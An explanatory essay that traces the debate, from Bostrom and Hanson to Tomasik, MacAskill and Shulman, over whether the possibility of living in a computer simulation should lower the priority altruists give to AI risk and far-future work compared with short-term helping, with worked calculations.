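# Should the simulation hypothesis change how much priority AI risk and the far future get?

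## The simulation argument and the first advice on how to act, 2001 to 2003

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the world we observe are part of a computer simulation. Most writing about it concerns whether it is true and whether anyone could find out. A smaller literature, which began in 2001, is about what people should do if it might be true. Part of that literature is relevant to some people who want to do as much good as possible and are deciding between work on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and work that helps people or animals alive now, such as handing out bednets against malaria or improving conditions on factory farms. Should they choose differently if they learn that the world may be simulated, and that simulated worlds may tend to end early?

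### The case for the far future

The usual argument for the AI work draws on longtermism, the view that our actions' effects on the very long-run future are at least among the things that matter most. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite estimates that about 100 trillion more people will live if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. Their benchmark for short-term help is distributing bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or a fortieth of a life for every $100. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, spending $100 on preventing extinction does as much good as spending it on bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by one part in four quadrillion. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the best spending on the far future does many times better than bednets in expected value, which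 is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

AI risk is prominent in this reasoning because an AI catastrophe could be permanent and come soon. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has considered AI risk the world's most pressing problem since 2016. According to its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, companies will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, developers do not know how to control those goals reliably, and power over humans would help such systems achieve almost any goal. If the systems took that power, humanity would have no say in anything that happened afterwards. 80,000 Hours also thinks that too few people work on the problem and that more work would help.

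### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated a draft of the simulation argument in 2001. The published version, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), starts by assuming that a computer would be conscious if it replicated the processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. Bostrom notes that this assumption is somewhat controversial.

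Bostrom estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that simulating the whole mental history of humankind (100 billion people living 50 years each) would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Multiplying out those figures gives about ten times more, but the difference is too small to affect the argument. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using designs that engineers have already outlined, could perform 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate humankind's entire mental history in a small fraction of a second. The simulators could save computation by leaving out the inside of the Earth and filling in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. A technologically mature civilization could therefore run an enormous number of ancestor simulations, which are simulations of a civilization's history detailed enough that the people in them are conscious.

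The rest is counting. Let p be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that reach maturity, i the fraction of mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each interested civilization runs. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain about the same number of people, then

simulated share of all people like us = (p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1).

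Take 1,000 unsimulated civilizations. Ten of them reach maturity, one of those ten is interested, and that one runs a million simulations. There are then a million simulated histories and 1,000 unsimulated ones, and 99.9% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Because n is so large, only a minute value of p or i can keep the share low, as these invented figures show:

| Case | Reach maturity (p) | Interested (i) | Simulations each (n) | Simulated share |
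|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fraction is minute | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| Almost none reach maturity | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 million | 0.01% |
| Almost none are interested | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.001% |

Bostrom then argues that if a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no evidence about which group you are in, you should think the probability that you are simulated is x. He compares this to carrying a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 60% of the population carried it and you had never been tested, you should think there is a 60% chance that you carry it.

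Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization reaches technological maturity, almost no mature civilization runs many simulations of its past, or we are almost certainly simulated. Someone who thinks that civilizations nearly always destroy themselves can therefore accept the whole argument and still reject the simulation hypothesis. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggests spreading one's belief roughly evenly over the three possibilities. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom 2025) gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but no number, though Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, traces a figure of about 20% to Bostrom and one of about 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers.

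Longtermists also use the estimate of 10⁴² operations per second. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) uses it to calculate that each century we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies means about 10³⁸ fewer human lives, most of them lived on computers. He concludes that the top priority for utilitarians should be reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential). This connects longtermism to the simulation argument, because anyone who expects the future to contain that much computing has to explain why so little of it would go to simulating people like us.

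### Hanson's essay

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, read Bostrom's draft and drew practical advice from it. In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) argues that the possibility of being simulated should affect how we live even without specific clues that we are simulated, such as a glitch. Many people had assumed otherwise. He says decisions should rest on an average over the different worlds you might be in, weighted by how likely each is. If you think it 20% likely that you are simulated, then what an act would bring about in a simulation gets a fifth of the weight. Any consequence you care about that differs between a simulated and an unsimulated world should therefore shift your decisions somewhat.

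Which consequences of our actions would differ in a simulation depends on what simulations are like, which Hanson infers by analogy with the ones people make today. Some would be for historical research, but perhaps the vast majority would be for entertainment. If every simulation reproduced all of history exactly, including the indefinite future, living in one would change hardly anything, except for people who want to influence "real" history or impress "real" people. But full detail takes a lot of computation. Engineers who simulate a vibrating aircraft wing compute the parts that bend most in finer detail, and Hanson expects simulators of history to save computation too, by ending the simulation at some boundary in space and time.

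His example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation might last a single night and include only the people in the building and a few visible from it. If the guest got bored and went for a walk, the simulators might erase the partygoers and create people in the street instead. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to go on living would try to keep everyone amused and indoors. Saving for retirement would make little sense, as would giving to the poor in Ethiopia, since the simulation would not include them.

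Nobody knows anything that specific, so Hanson looks for advice that would apply in most of the possible simulations. If few simulations run through all of human history, the world is more likely to end soon than it otherwise would be, so he says you should care less about your own future and humanity's, and live more for today. If simulators fill in distant people with crude programs or recycled records, your effects on the rest of the world matter less. Simulators probably prefer pivotal people and events, which makes the events around you more likely to be pivotal. Hanson sees this as a reason to take part in them, and perhaps to keep an interesting one from ending, since the simulation might end with it. Because simulators also like to be entertained, he recommends being funny, outrageous or heroic. He also recommends keeping famous people happy, since simulators may be playing them,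 and living in a way simulators would praise, in case they reward and punish people. Finally, the history they are copying led to rich descendants, so he suggests trying to make your own world look as if it is heading the same way.

Hanson uses "should" to mean satisfying the ordinary human preferences to live long and avoid pain, for others to do so too, to be well thought of, and to have influence. This leaves open what an impartial altruist, who counts everyone's welfare equally, should do. Flattering celebrities to avoid deletion helps such a person only if it keeps the whole world running. The points about short simulations and crudely simulated strangers still apply, but a short future lowers the value of work on AI risk, while strangers without experiences lower the value of bednets. Hanson does not weigh these effects against each other.

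He does not estimate sizes either, and they matter a good deal here. If the chance of being in a short-lived simulation is 20%, work on the far future keeps 80% of its value. If the chance is 99.9%, it keeps a thousandth, and the $100 in the earlier example has to lower the risk of extinction by one part in four trillion, where one part in four quadrillion was enough before. That is still a very small reduction, so the shortness of simulations does not on its own overturn the longtermist's calculation, although Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, later used it as one input when he directly compared the two kinds of work.

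### The argument over motives

Hanson announced the essay on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in radical technological change, and the programmer Hal Finney raised the main objection within hours. In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Finney (2001) counted 21 "if"s in the essay and complained that everything depended on what the simulators wanted. He thought one could find a plausible story that reversed almost every piece of advice. For instance, simulators might be exploring alternative histories and be bored by a world that got rich as expected. Or they might be steering events along a fixed path, so that working for a richer world would achieve nothing. Finney thought it "virtually impossible" to draw any meaningful conclusion.

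Hanson replied the same day that people could say the same about any discussion of the distant future, including interstellar colonization or a world of AIs, and that it was sensible to rely on the predictions that deserve most confidence. This is a fair answer for advice based on the claim that simulations are often cut short, since that depends more on the resources needed to run them, which simulators would have to supply whatever they were trying to do. It is a weak answer for advice that depends on whether simulators like drama or prosperity, because that is a matter of taste and the stories on either side may well cancel out.

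Finney objected to that point as well. He said that if our descendants are simulating us, human history must last long enough for simulations to become common, which is a reason for optimism. Hanson conceded that this was a good point, but Bostrom argued in the same thread that simulations can be common even if very few civilizations reach maturity, because each one that does may run a vast number. He said that the simulators may then end a simulation just before its people reach maturity, because simulating a mature civilization takes far more computing power than simulating one like ours. Kind simulators, he added, might move people into a simpler "heaven" afterwards.

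In another message that day, Bostrom thought it fairly likely that "simulators will often terminate simulations when they become expensive", and concluded that our best hope is that mature civilizations hardly ever run ancestor simulations. This is more troubling for longtermists than a simulated party that stops at midnight, because the computing that would make our future so valuable would also make it expensive to simulate. A shutdown for that reason would remove the part of the future on which their case depends.

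Lee Corbin, another member of the list, disputed the idea that strangers would be simulated only crudely. In a message Hanson forwarded, Corbin argued that people would simulate the past mainly to answer questions such as what would have happened if Germany had lost the war (a joke implying that in the real history Germany won). Corbin added that history may be so chaotic that a useful answer requires simulating a billion people or more in full. The people you meet in the street would then be real and have a moral claim on you, though Corbin agreed that one should perhaps live more for today. Hanson answered that someone studying one battle, or visiting one party, would not need to simulate the whole world.

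In his 2003 paper, Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single person's life would have to outnumber ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them. By the same reasoning, it would take some 18 trillion one-day parties of 100 guests to contain as much experience as one full human history. But the parties would take about as much computing in total as the full history, since most of the computing goes to simulating brains, so their small size doesn't settle the question in Corbin's favor. The answer depends on how simulators divide their computing between large and small projects, which brings back Finney's question about motives.

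### Bostrom on how to live

Bostrom has always recommended changing very little. His 2003 paper calls the implications "not all that radical". His reason is close to Finney's: ordinary empirical study of our world is the best guide to how simulators have set it up, and we understand their ways too poorly to revise much. He was blunter in an interview with *New Scientist*. *Life's a sim and then you're deleted* (Brooks 2002) quotes him as saying that anyone who changed their life because of the argument "would be a mad loony".

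Bostrom's research in those years took the same approach. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) ranks the ways humanity could suddenly go extinct in rough order of probability, and puts simulation shutdown third, one place above badly programmed superintelligence. Yet its rule of thumb is still to maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster. *Astronomical Waste* makes no deduction for the possibility that the world is a simulation that will stop before anyone settles the galaxies, even though it cites his simulation paper.

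Bostrom's 2025 FAQ is milder in tone. He writes that, to a first approximation, we should do the same things whether or not we are simulated, and he recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. He grants that Hanson's considerations may be sound but finds them quite weak and partly outweighed by others, and the chance that the hypothesis is false weakens them further. These judgments concern everyday conduct, most of which is worthwhile however long the world lasts. The value of work on the far future depends on how long the world lasts, but Bostrom does not discuss how to choose between that work and short-term helping. He makes an exception for machine superintelligence, where he thinks simulation-related considerations are plausibly important to what such a system would choose to do and to how people should create it.

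## Tomasik's calculation, 2013 to 2018

In May 2013 Pablo Stafforini posted *The simulation argument and human extinction* on Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians. Stafforini (2013) considered each of Bostrom's three options. If humanity is going to die out before it reaches technological maturity, trying to prevent extinction achieves little. If we are simulated, the simulators would plausibly restart the simulation soon after its people killed themselves, so little would be lost. Extinction is about as bad as classical utilitarians take it to be only if mature civilizations never run ancestor simulations. Stafforini therefore concluded that if you think our descendants might run such simulations, you should find extinction "much less serious than you thought it was".

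The step about restarting is a guess about what simulators want, the kind Finney had objected to in 2001. Aron Vallinder raised a different problem in the same thread. If each option has a probability of one third, work on existential risk keeps a third of its value, which is still astronomical. Vallinder thought this would hold for any reasonable way of dividing the probabilities.

That is a good answer to an argument that only lowers the value of the far future. But Brian Tomasik, who says Stafforini's post got him interested in the topic, noticed that the simulation argument also raises the value of short-term helping. If your world is one of a huge number of simulated worlds, and people just like you are making the same choice in all of them, a good deed done here happens in the others too.

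### The first version

Tomasik first quantified this in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He measures populations in units of the number of people alive in 2014, so helping everyone on Earth counts as 1. The far future contains N of these units, and a fraction f of its people are simulated and think they are on Earth around 2014. That makes N × f simulated populations for the one unsimulated population, so your chance of belonging to the unsimulated one is about 1/(N × f).

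Two more letters describe the work itself. The intensity of future people's experiences, relative to ours, is i. The letter e stands for how much less likely an action is to have its intended effect when it aims at the far future, so that e = 10⁻⁶ means a million times less likely. Far-future work matters only if you are unsimulated, in which case N units of people are at stake. Its expected value is

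1/(N × f) × N × i × e = i × e / f,

while short-term helping is worth 1. With i = 10², e = 10⁻⁶ and f = 10⁻⁴, the ratio is exactly 1 and the two kinds of work are equally good.

N cancels out because a future a thousand times larger puts a thousand times as much at stake but also contains a thousand times as many simulated people who wrongly think they can influence it. The usual case for longtermism depends mostly on N being large, so this cancellation is a bigger threat to it than a discount of one third.

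### The 2016 formula

Tomasik (2016) expanded the comment into a full essay, *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*. Future fanaticism is his name for the view that far-future effects outweigh short-term ones so heavily that short-term effects are negligible in themselves. He probably held a similar view from about 2006 to 2013. In a later comment, he said that the specific calculations were probably original but that others had already discussed the basic idea.

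The essay measures experience in years of a typical human life, and simpler minds count for less. A year of a fly's life might count as a hundredth of a human year, for example. The result is a ratio, L/S, which is the value of far-future work divided by the value of short-term helping. It depends on five quantities:

| Term | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | Experience on Earth over the next century or two | E/N is perhaps below 10⁻³⁰ |
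| N | Experience that an average civilization about to settle space goes on to compute | (see E) |
| T | How much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience | 10⁴ |
| D | Discount for how much harder it is to help beings in the far future | 10⁻³ |
| F | Share of all the experience computed by advanced civilizations that consists of detailed simulations of planets at about our stage | 10⁻⁶ |

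The calculation starts with one unsimulated planet whose inhabitants are about to settle space. On average, they will compute an amount N of experience. A fraction F of N goes into detailed simulations of planets like theirs, and each simulated planet contains about E of experience, so there are F × N / E simulated planets for every unsimulated one.

Far-future work pays off only on the unsimulated planet, since the simulations stop too soon, and there it is worth N × T × D. Short-term helping pays off on all the planets. It is worth E on the unsimulated one and F × N on the simulated ones together. Dividing the first value by the second gives

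L/S = (N × T × D) / (E + F × N) = T × D / (E/N + F).

This assumes that simulators pick planets in proportion to how common they are. Tomasik states this assumption in his longer derivation, which tracks Earth separately. If simulators were unusually interested in humans, there would be more simulated Earths for each real one, and L/S would be lower.

F covers only simulations in which most of the people and animals who seem to exist really have experiences, so it excludes Hanson's one-night party. Neither bednets nor AI safety research would achieve anything in such a small simulation, so simulations of this kind lower the value of both by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

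The bottom of the fraction, E/N + F, is roughly equal to whichever of its two parts is larger. Once the future is big enough for E/N to be far below F, making it even bigger changes nothing, and L/S settles at T × D / F. With Tomasik's figures for T and D, it works out like this:

| Size of the future (N/E) | Simulated planets per unsimulated one, if F = 10⁻⁶ | L/S if F = 10⁻⁶ | L/S if F = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
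| 10³ | 0.001 | about 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 5 × 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10¹³ |
| 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | 10⁷ | 10³¹ |

The bottom row shows the main result. Far-future work is 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term helping if nobody ever simulates planets like ours, and 10⁷ times if such simulations make up a millionth of all computed experience.

### Where the numbers come from

Tomasik builds D from two guessed factors. The first is 0.1, for uncertainty about whether an action will help or harm. Someone might be 75% sure that an action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, which leaves a net 50% after subtracting the 25% chance that it increases them. On far-future questions, Tomasik is more often about 53% sure, which leaves a net 6%. The second factor is 0.01, for lost influence, because later generations may hold different values and undo our work, and advanced AI systems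 may not keep the values people try to give them.

T is high because future minds may have far more intense experiences than ours. If just 0.01% of future experience is 100 million times as intense as the average on Earth, T is 10⁴. For F, Tomasik supposes that a ten-thousandth of computed experience goes to ancestor simulations of some sort, which is what a 0.05% chance that advanced civilizations spend 20% on them would imply. He also supposes that 1% of those simulations cover the period just before a civilization settles space. He admits that the true share could be close to 100% or below 10⁻¹⁵.

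Tomasik deliberately set each figure above what he would consider a reasonable middle estimate, because small chances of extreme values can dominate an expected value. A high T favors the far future and a high F favors short-term helping, so the adjustments partly offset each other. A proper calculation would average L and S separately over all possible values, but he avoided this because he would have had to make up complete probability distributions.

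Tomasik's answer depends heavily on his guesses. The i, e and f in his LessWrong comment play nearly the same roles as T, D and F. By 2016 he had raised the first by a factor of 100, raised the second by a factor of 1,000 and cut the third by a factor of 100, and the answer had risen from 1 to 10,000,000. He had no measurements to support either set of guesses.

F is a share, so it cannot exceed 1, which limits how far simulations can lower L/S. Since T × D is 10 on Tomasik's figures, L/S cannot fall below about 10 even if advanced civilizations do nothing except simulate planets like ours, because those simulations are part of the same total, N, that far-future work is trying to influence. Short-term helping wins only if the far future is also much harder to influence than Tomasik supposes. With his values for T and F, D would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰, ten million times smaller than his guess.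 If future experience is no more intense than ours, so that T is 1, D would still have to be below 10⁻⁶.

Tomasik expects that closer study would still put the far future ahead, though "by much less than a naive future fanatic would have thought". He favors a mixture of short-term work, far-future work and research on how to choose between them, though he says that someone who simply maximizes expected value might do mostly far-future work.

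### Acting as if unsimulated

A longtermist might answer that far-future work should still take priority because we might not be simulated. Tomasik quotes a version of this argument attributed to Michael Vassar: if you think you are Napoleon, and everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter so much if you are right. By the same reasoning, there must be some chance that nobody runs simulations, and far-future work would then be worth so much more than anything else that it dominates the expected value.

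Whether this works depends on what you think you are deciding. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. An experimenter puts a woman to sleep and tosses a fair coin. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Between the two wakings, he gives her a drug that makes her forget the first.

Suppose that at each waking she can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were picked at random from the observers in her reference class, here all the wakings in the experiment. Her chance of tails stays at one half, because she was certain to wake at least once either way. If she considers only the ticket in front of her, she expects to lose 10 cents and should refuse it. But she will make the same choice every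 time she wakes. If she considers all the tickets, buying loses 60 cents on heads and gains 80 cents on tails, an average gain of 10 cents, so she should buy.

Under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of her own act, she considers the single ticket. Under evidential decision theory, which also counts her choice as evidence about other people's choices, she considers all the tickets. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory also takes the linked choices into account, but without assigning any probability to which waking this is.

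In this literature, a person's copies are all the instances of that person, simulated or not, whose decisions match because they run the same decision process. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik explains that he adopted Armstrong's way of thinking in 2015. He argues that if several computers run the same program, the program makes its choice on all of them at once. In his view, you are likewise both simulated and unsimulated, and you should consider what happens everywhere your decision process is running.

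When F is known, L/S is the same whether a person counts as one individual or decides for all copies. A large number of simulated planets lowers the ratio in the first case because far-future work has only a small chance of mattering, and in the second because short-term helping happens many times over.

The two ways of deciding come apart when you are unsure whether simulations exist. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that nobody runs any and a 90% chance that F is 10⁻⁶, with E/N at 10⁻³⁰. The values below are in multiples of what short-term helping achieves on one planet:

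| What you count | No simulations (10%) | F = 10⁻⁶ (90%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One individual: far-future work | 10³¹ | 10⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| One individual: short-term helping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All copies: far-future work | 10³¹ | 10³¹ | 10³¹ |
| All copies: short-term helping | 1 | 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ |

A person who reasons as one individual, using the self-sampling assumption and causal decision theory, gets a ratio of about 10³⁰. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance, as the Napoleon argument implies. A person deciding for all copies gets about 1.1 × 10⁷, barely more than if simulations were certain, because short-term helping also has astronomical stakes in this case. Even if that person were 99.99% sure that nobody runs simulations, the ratio would rise only to 10¹¹.

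The lower figure depends on several assumptions about copies. Simulations have to reproduce your thinking well enough that your copies choose what you choose, though Tomasik allows for random differences in single neurons. You have to treat their choices as part of what you are deciding, which causal decision theorists reject. You also have to care about strangers in your copies' worlds as much as those in your own. An impartial altruist would, but Armstrong shows that the right decision in such puzzles changes with how much the copies value one another's welfare. If the simulated people who resemble you all decide independently, your choice helps in only one world, and under the self-sampling assumption the figure returns to 10³⁰.

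A causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption also gets the lower figure, 1.1 × 10⁷, without counting anything the copies do. The assumption is that your existence favors hypotheses on which more observers have your evidence. If simulations exist, there are 10²⁴ times as many people in your position, so the assumption cuts the 10% chance that there are no simulations to about 10⁻²⁵. This fits Armstrong's observation that evidential decision theory with the self-sampling assumption generally leads to the same decisions as causal decision theory with the self-indication assumption.

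### Other objections

Some simulations might run as long as a real civilization lasts, which would give our simulated copies a far future to influence. Tomasik replies that F already reflects this. Nearly all of a long simulation takes place after its people have settled space, so hardly any of it counts as simulating planets at our stage. If planets like ours made up 10⁻²⁰ of the experience in long simulations, and there were no short ones, F would be at most 10⁻²⁰ and L/S at least 10²¹.

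He thinks it unreasonable to be confident that F is that small. Most computer processes and most companies are short-lived, and he expects the same of simulations. His result holds even if short simulations use only a millionth of all computing. The whole dispute therefore depends on F, which is what later critics focused on.

Another objection is that duplicates may not add value. If a thousand simulations contain the same people having the same experiences, helping the people in all of them might be no better than helping those in one. Tomasik adds that this would also lower the value of a far future full of duplicates, though perhaps by less, since future civilizations might make their minds more varied. He makes this point in the revision of the essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with future suffering, dates to March 2018.

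He rejects the view anyway, partly because of an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so if duplicates added nothing, causing pain would never make anything worse. Tomasik also expects simulations to differ in small ways. This second reply works only if the differences are large enough for the people to count separately but small enough that your copies still make the same choices. Someone who cares little about duplicates may also care little about near-duplicates, although Tomasik points out that this person would have to consider the deaths of two very similar twins less bad than the deaths of two very different people.

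One objection is that simulated people may not be conscious. Tomasik replies that in that case, the minds that would make the far future so valuable probably would not be conscious either, because most of them would be digital. Someone who is unsure can give simulated people less weight, but this changes little unless the chance that they are conscious is tiny. The reply is weaker against someone who expects biological settlers to fill the galaxy, because that future would be valuable even if no simulated people were conscious.

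Vallinder suggested in 2013 that simulators might run histories like ours to find out how civilizations avoid disaster, so research on existential risk inside a simulation could help the unsimulated world. Tomasik finds this weak. Simulators who wanted answers would do better to ask advanced AI systems than to build a world of primates, and if they only want to watch how civilizations develop, that gives us no reason to do one thing rather than another. We might also not want to help them, because we might not share their values. He adds that one simulation among many would contribute as little as one response to a survey of 5,000 people. This seems to conflict with his calculation, which adds up what all your copies do, but a researcher would learn little more from a thousand identical answers than from one.

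### What kind of far-future work

Tomasik is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering, and he would probably prefer that nobody settled space. His example of short-term helping is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. His example of far-future work is spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail, because the simulated animals would suffer.

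Tomasik also raises an "important and worrying" complication for the short-term example. A simulated Earth with fewer animals may need less computing, and the simulators may use the computing this frees to run more Earths. He replies that most of the computing may go to things like weather and soil, so removing animals would save little. Slaughtering farm animals more humanely avoids the problem almost entirely, since it prevents suffering without much changing how much computing the simulation needs.

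D depends on the kind of far-future work Tomasik chose. Half of the reasoning behind it is that later generations or AI systems may reverse a change in values. Tomasik remarks that people who want to prevent human extinction may not need to discount as much, since preventing it does not carry the same risk of drift, but he gives no figure for them. If they dropped his factor of 0.01 entirely, D would be 0.1, L/S would be 10⁹, and the lowest value it could reach would be about 1,000.

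## Pivotal times, shutdown risk and the case for AI risk work, 2019 to 2022

Tomasik's formula assumes that simulators choose planets in proportion to how common they are. The philosopher William MacAskill, Greaves's coauthor, gave a reason to think they would choose times like ours more often than that. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the belief that altruists can influence the long-run future more now than at any other time. Many longtermists hold this belief, often because they expect advanced AI soon. MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if you would rather give extra resources for direct work to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second.

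### MacAskill's simulation update

One of his arguments against the belief has two premises. The first is that if you seem to be living at the most influential time ever, you are much more likely to be simulated than not. Our descendants would probably study such a time more than any other, just as historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. In 2001, Hanson had made a similar guess about pivotal events.

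The second premise is that the case for work on AI safety and existential risk is much weaker in a simulation. A simulated future is more likely to be short, and making it longer may not add any experience overall, because the simulators would otherwise use the computer for another simulation. We are also probably missing something important about how to act in a simulation. MacAskill concludes that the signs of living at a pivotal time should not make us much more confident that we live at the most influential time and are unsimulated, which is the claim that matters for action.

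A commenter pointed out that the first premise depends on how likely you thought the simulation hypothesis was beforehand, as well as on simulators being especially interested in pivotal times. If simulated people are ten times as likely as unsimulated people to find themselves at a seemingly pivotal time, someone who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should move to 91%, but someone who gave it 1% should move only to 9%. The commenter also warned against counting the same evidence twice, since the original simulation argument already relies heavily on the idea that our period would interest simulators.

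Another commenter compared three explanations of why our time seems so influential, assuming that each would be equally likely to create that impression. The last column changes one of the commenter's starting figures, raising the chance of convincing but mistaken arguments from 1% to 10%:

| Explanation | Starting probability | After the update | If mistaken arguments start at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
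| We really live at the most influential time | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| We are simulated | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| The arguments are convincing but wrong | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The result also depends on the starting probability that we live at the most influential time. MacAskill suggested about 1 in 100,000. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in the comments for something like 1 in 20, because events that settle the future can happen only once and so tend to come early. If Ord's figure is used in the first row and the commenter's other two figures stay the same, the probability of being simulated rises only to about 63%.

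MacAskill was reluctant to rely on the argument. He preferred "more banal hypotheses", such as that the arguments for living at a pivotal time are weak. He left the simulation argument out when he turned the post into an academic article, and said in a 2020 forum discussion that this was mainly because of space and academic convention. He still thought the argument was important, and said that reflecting on how surprising our position would be had made him think it more likely that we are in a simulation.

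### The president and the janitor

In 2022, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objected to a related idea, that unusually important people have extra reason to think they are simulated. He compared Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose each thinks there is a 60% chance that something prevents simulated people like us from outnumbering unsimulated ones. If nothing prevents it, there are a billion simulations of all human history, and for each of those a billion more that feature only Trump.

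Trump has vastly more simulated counterparts than the janitor, but both should assign almost exactly 40% probability to being simulated. A billion counterparts already bring the probability close to its 40% ceiling, so extra ones add almost nothing. Even with ten simulations of all history, the janitor's figure would be 36%. Carlsmith suspects that the thought "aren't I improbably cool" persuades people more than it should.

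His point applies to times as well as people, but only if simulations of all history are common. In that case, people in fourth-century Indonesia should also have been nearly certain they were simulated. Suppose instead that for every 100 unsimulated histories there is one simulation of all history and 1,000 simulations of our decades. The Indonesians' probability of being simulated would then be about 1%, and ours about 91%. MacAskill's first premise is therefore strongest if simulators save resources in the way Hanson expected.

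### Influence across all copies

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, argued in the comments that the second premise does not follow even if simulations of pivotal times are very common. In his example, people at a pivotal time influence 10⁶⁰ future people and are simulated 10⁵⁰ times, while people at a less pivotal time influence 10⁵⁵ and are simulated 10⁴² times. In both cases, the unsimulated people have nearly all the influence, so Shulman thinks their situation should still determine what to do. He said this might change if simulations contained most of the value in history.

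The same figures give another answer for a person who counts only one individual's influence:

| | Pivotal time | Less pivotal time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the unsimulated person | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴² |
| Expected influence of one individual | 10¹⁰ people | 10¹³ people |
| Influence of all copies together | 10⁶⁰ people | 10⁵⁵ people |

MacAskill's reply in effect addressed the middle row. He thought it somewhat plausible that simulations reduce your chance of being unsimulated 1,000 times more at the most influential time than at the twentieth most influential. The most influential time is not 1,000 times as influential as the twentieth, so if he is right, you should give the possibility that you live at the twentieth more weight in your decisions than you did before considering simulations.

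A commenter objected that this combines the self-sampling assumption with causal decision theory, which together lead to different choices from those that someone coordinating all the copies would make. The same combination led Sleeping Beauty to refuse a ticket she would have done better to buy every time. If you instead accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) or count your copies' choices, you should do what is best for the most influential time. Another commenter said that even simulated people have reason to reduce existential risk, because their decision is linked to that of the original people whose survival made the simulations possible.

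A simpler reply, much like Vallinder's in 2013, was that even a 90% chance of being simulated would not change a utilitarian's priorities. In another forum discussion, a donor accepted that shutdown risk makes extinction less bad but still donated only to the Long-Term Future Fund, mainly to support AI safety.

### How much of the future shutdown removes

Shulman (2022) raised shutdown himself three years later, in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*. The forum post he was answering had argued that the risk of catastrophe will never fall to zero, and estimated that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. Shulman thought instead that a civilization that survives the next few centuries could become almost immune to extinction, because settling space would protect it against local disasters and aligned AI could block hostile AI and enforce treaties for billions of years.

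In the same thread, he put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, excluding simulation shutdown and divine intervention. He called shutdown "a hole in the argument" that such safety is possible, and a good reason not to say the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present.

Another participant replied that the size of the hole depends on how you model it. Suppose the population stays constant and the other risks are one in a million per century. You might be certain that the risk of shutdown is 0.9% per century, or you might think there is a 90% chance that it is 1% and a 10% chance that there is none. The average risk is the same, but the expected futures are very different:

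| Belief about shutdown | Expected future | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly no risk | 1,000,000 centuries | 99% |
| 90% chance of a 1% risk per century, 10% chance of none | about 100,000 centuries | 10% |
| Certainly a 0.9% risk per century | about 111 centuries | less than 1 in 10³⁹ |

A known risk compounds over the centuries, so it limits how much future we can expect, however safe civilization is in other ways. If you are unsure whether there is any risk, the future keeps its full value in the case where there is none. A 1/n chance that a shutdown risk exists therefore removes only about 1/n of the future's expected value, rather than reducing it n-fold as the participant wrote. If n is 10, the loss is about 10%.

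Uncertainty about shutdown therefore cannot close a gap of 50 orders of magnitude unless you are almost certain that the risk exists. Yet someone, apparently Shulman, later replied that simulation concerns need not be nearly certain to "drastically reduce" the gap between local and future-oriented actions. This makes sense if short-term helping also happens in a huge number of simulations, as in Tomasik's essay, which another participant linked to in the thread.

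### Estimating the risk without evidence

Nobody has observed simulators, so it is unclear what a figure for the risk could be based on. In a later exchange with the pseudonymous forum writer titotal, a commenter discussed a "humble cosmologist" who knows nothing about the risk. One way to express this ignorance is to spread your belief evenly over every order of magnitude, from a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. The average is then 0.43% a year, and nearly all of it comes from the small share of belief given to the highest risks.

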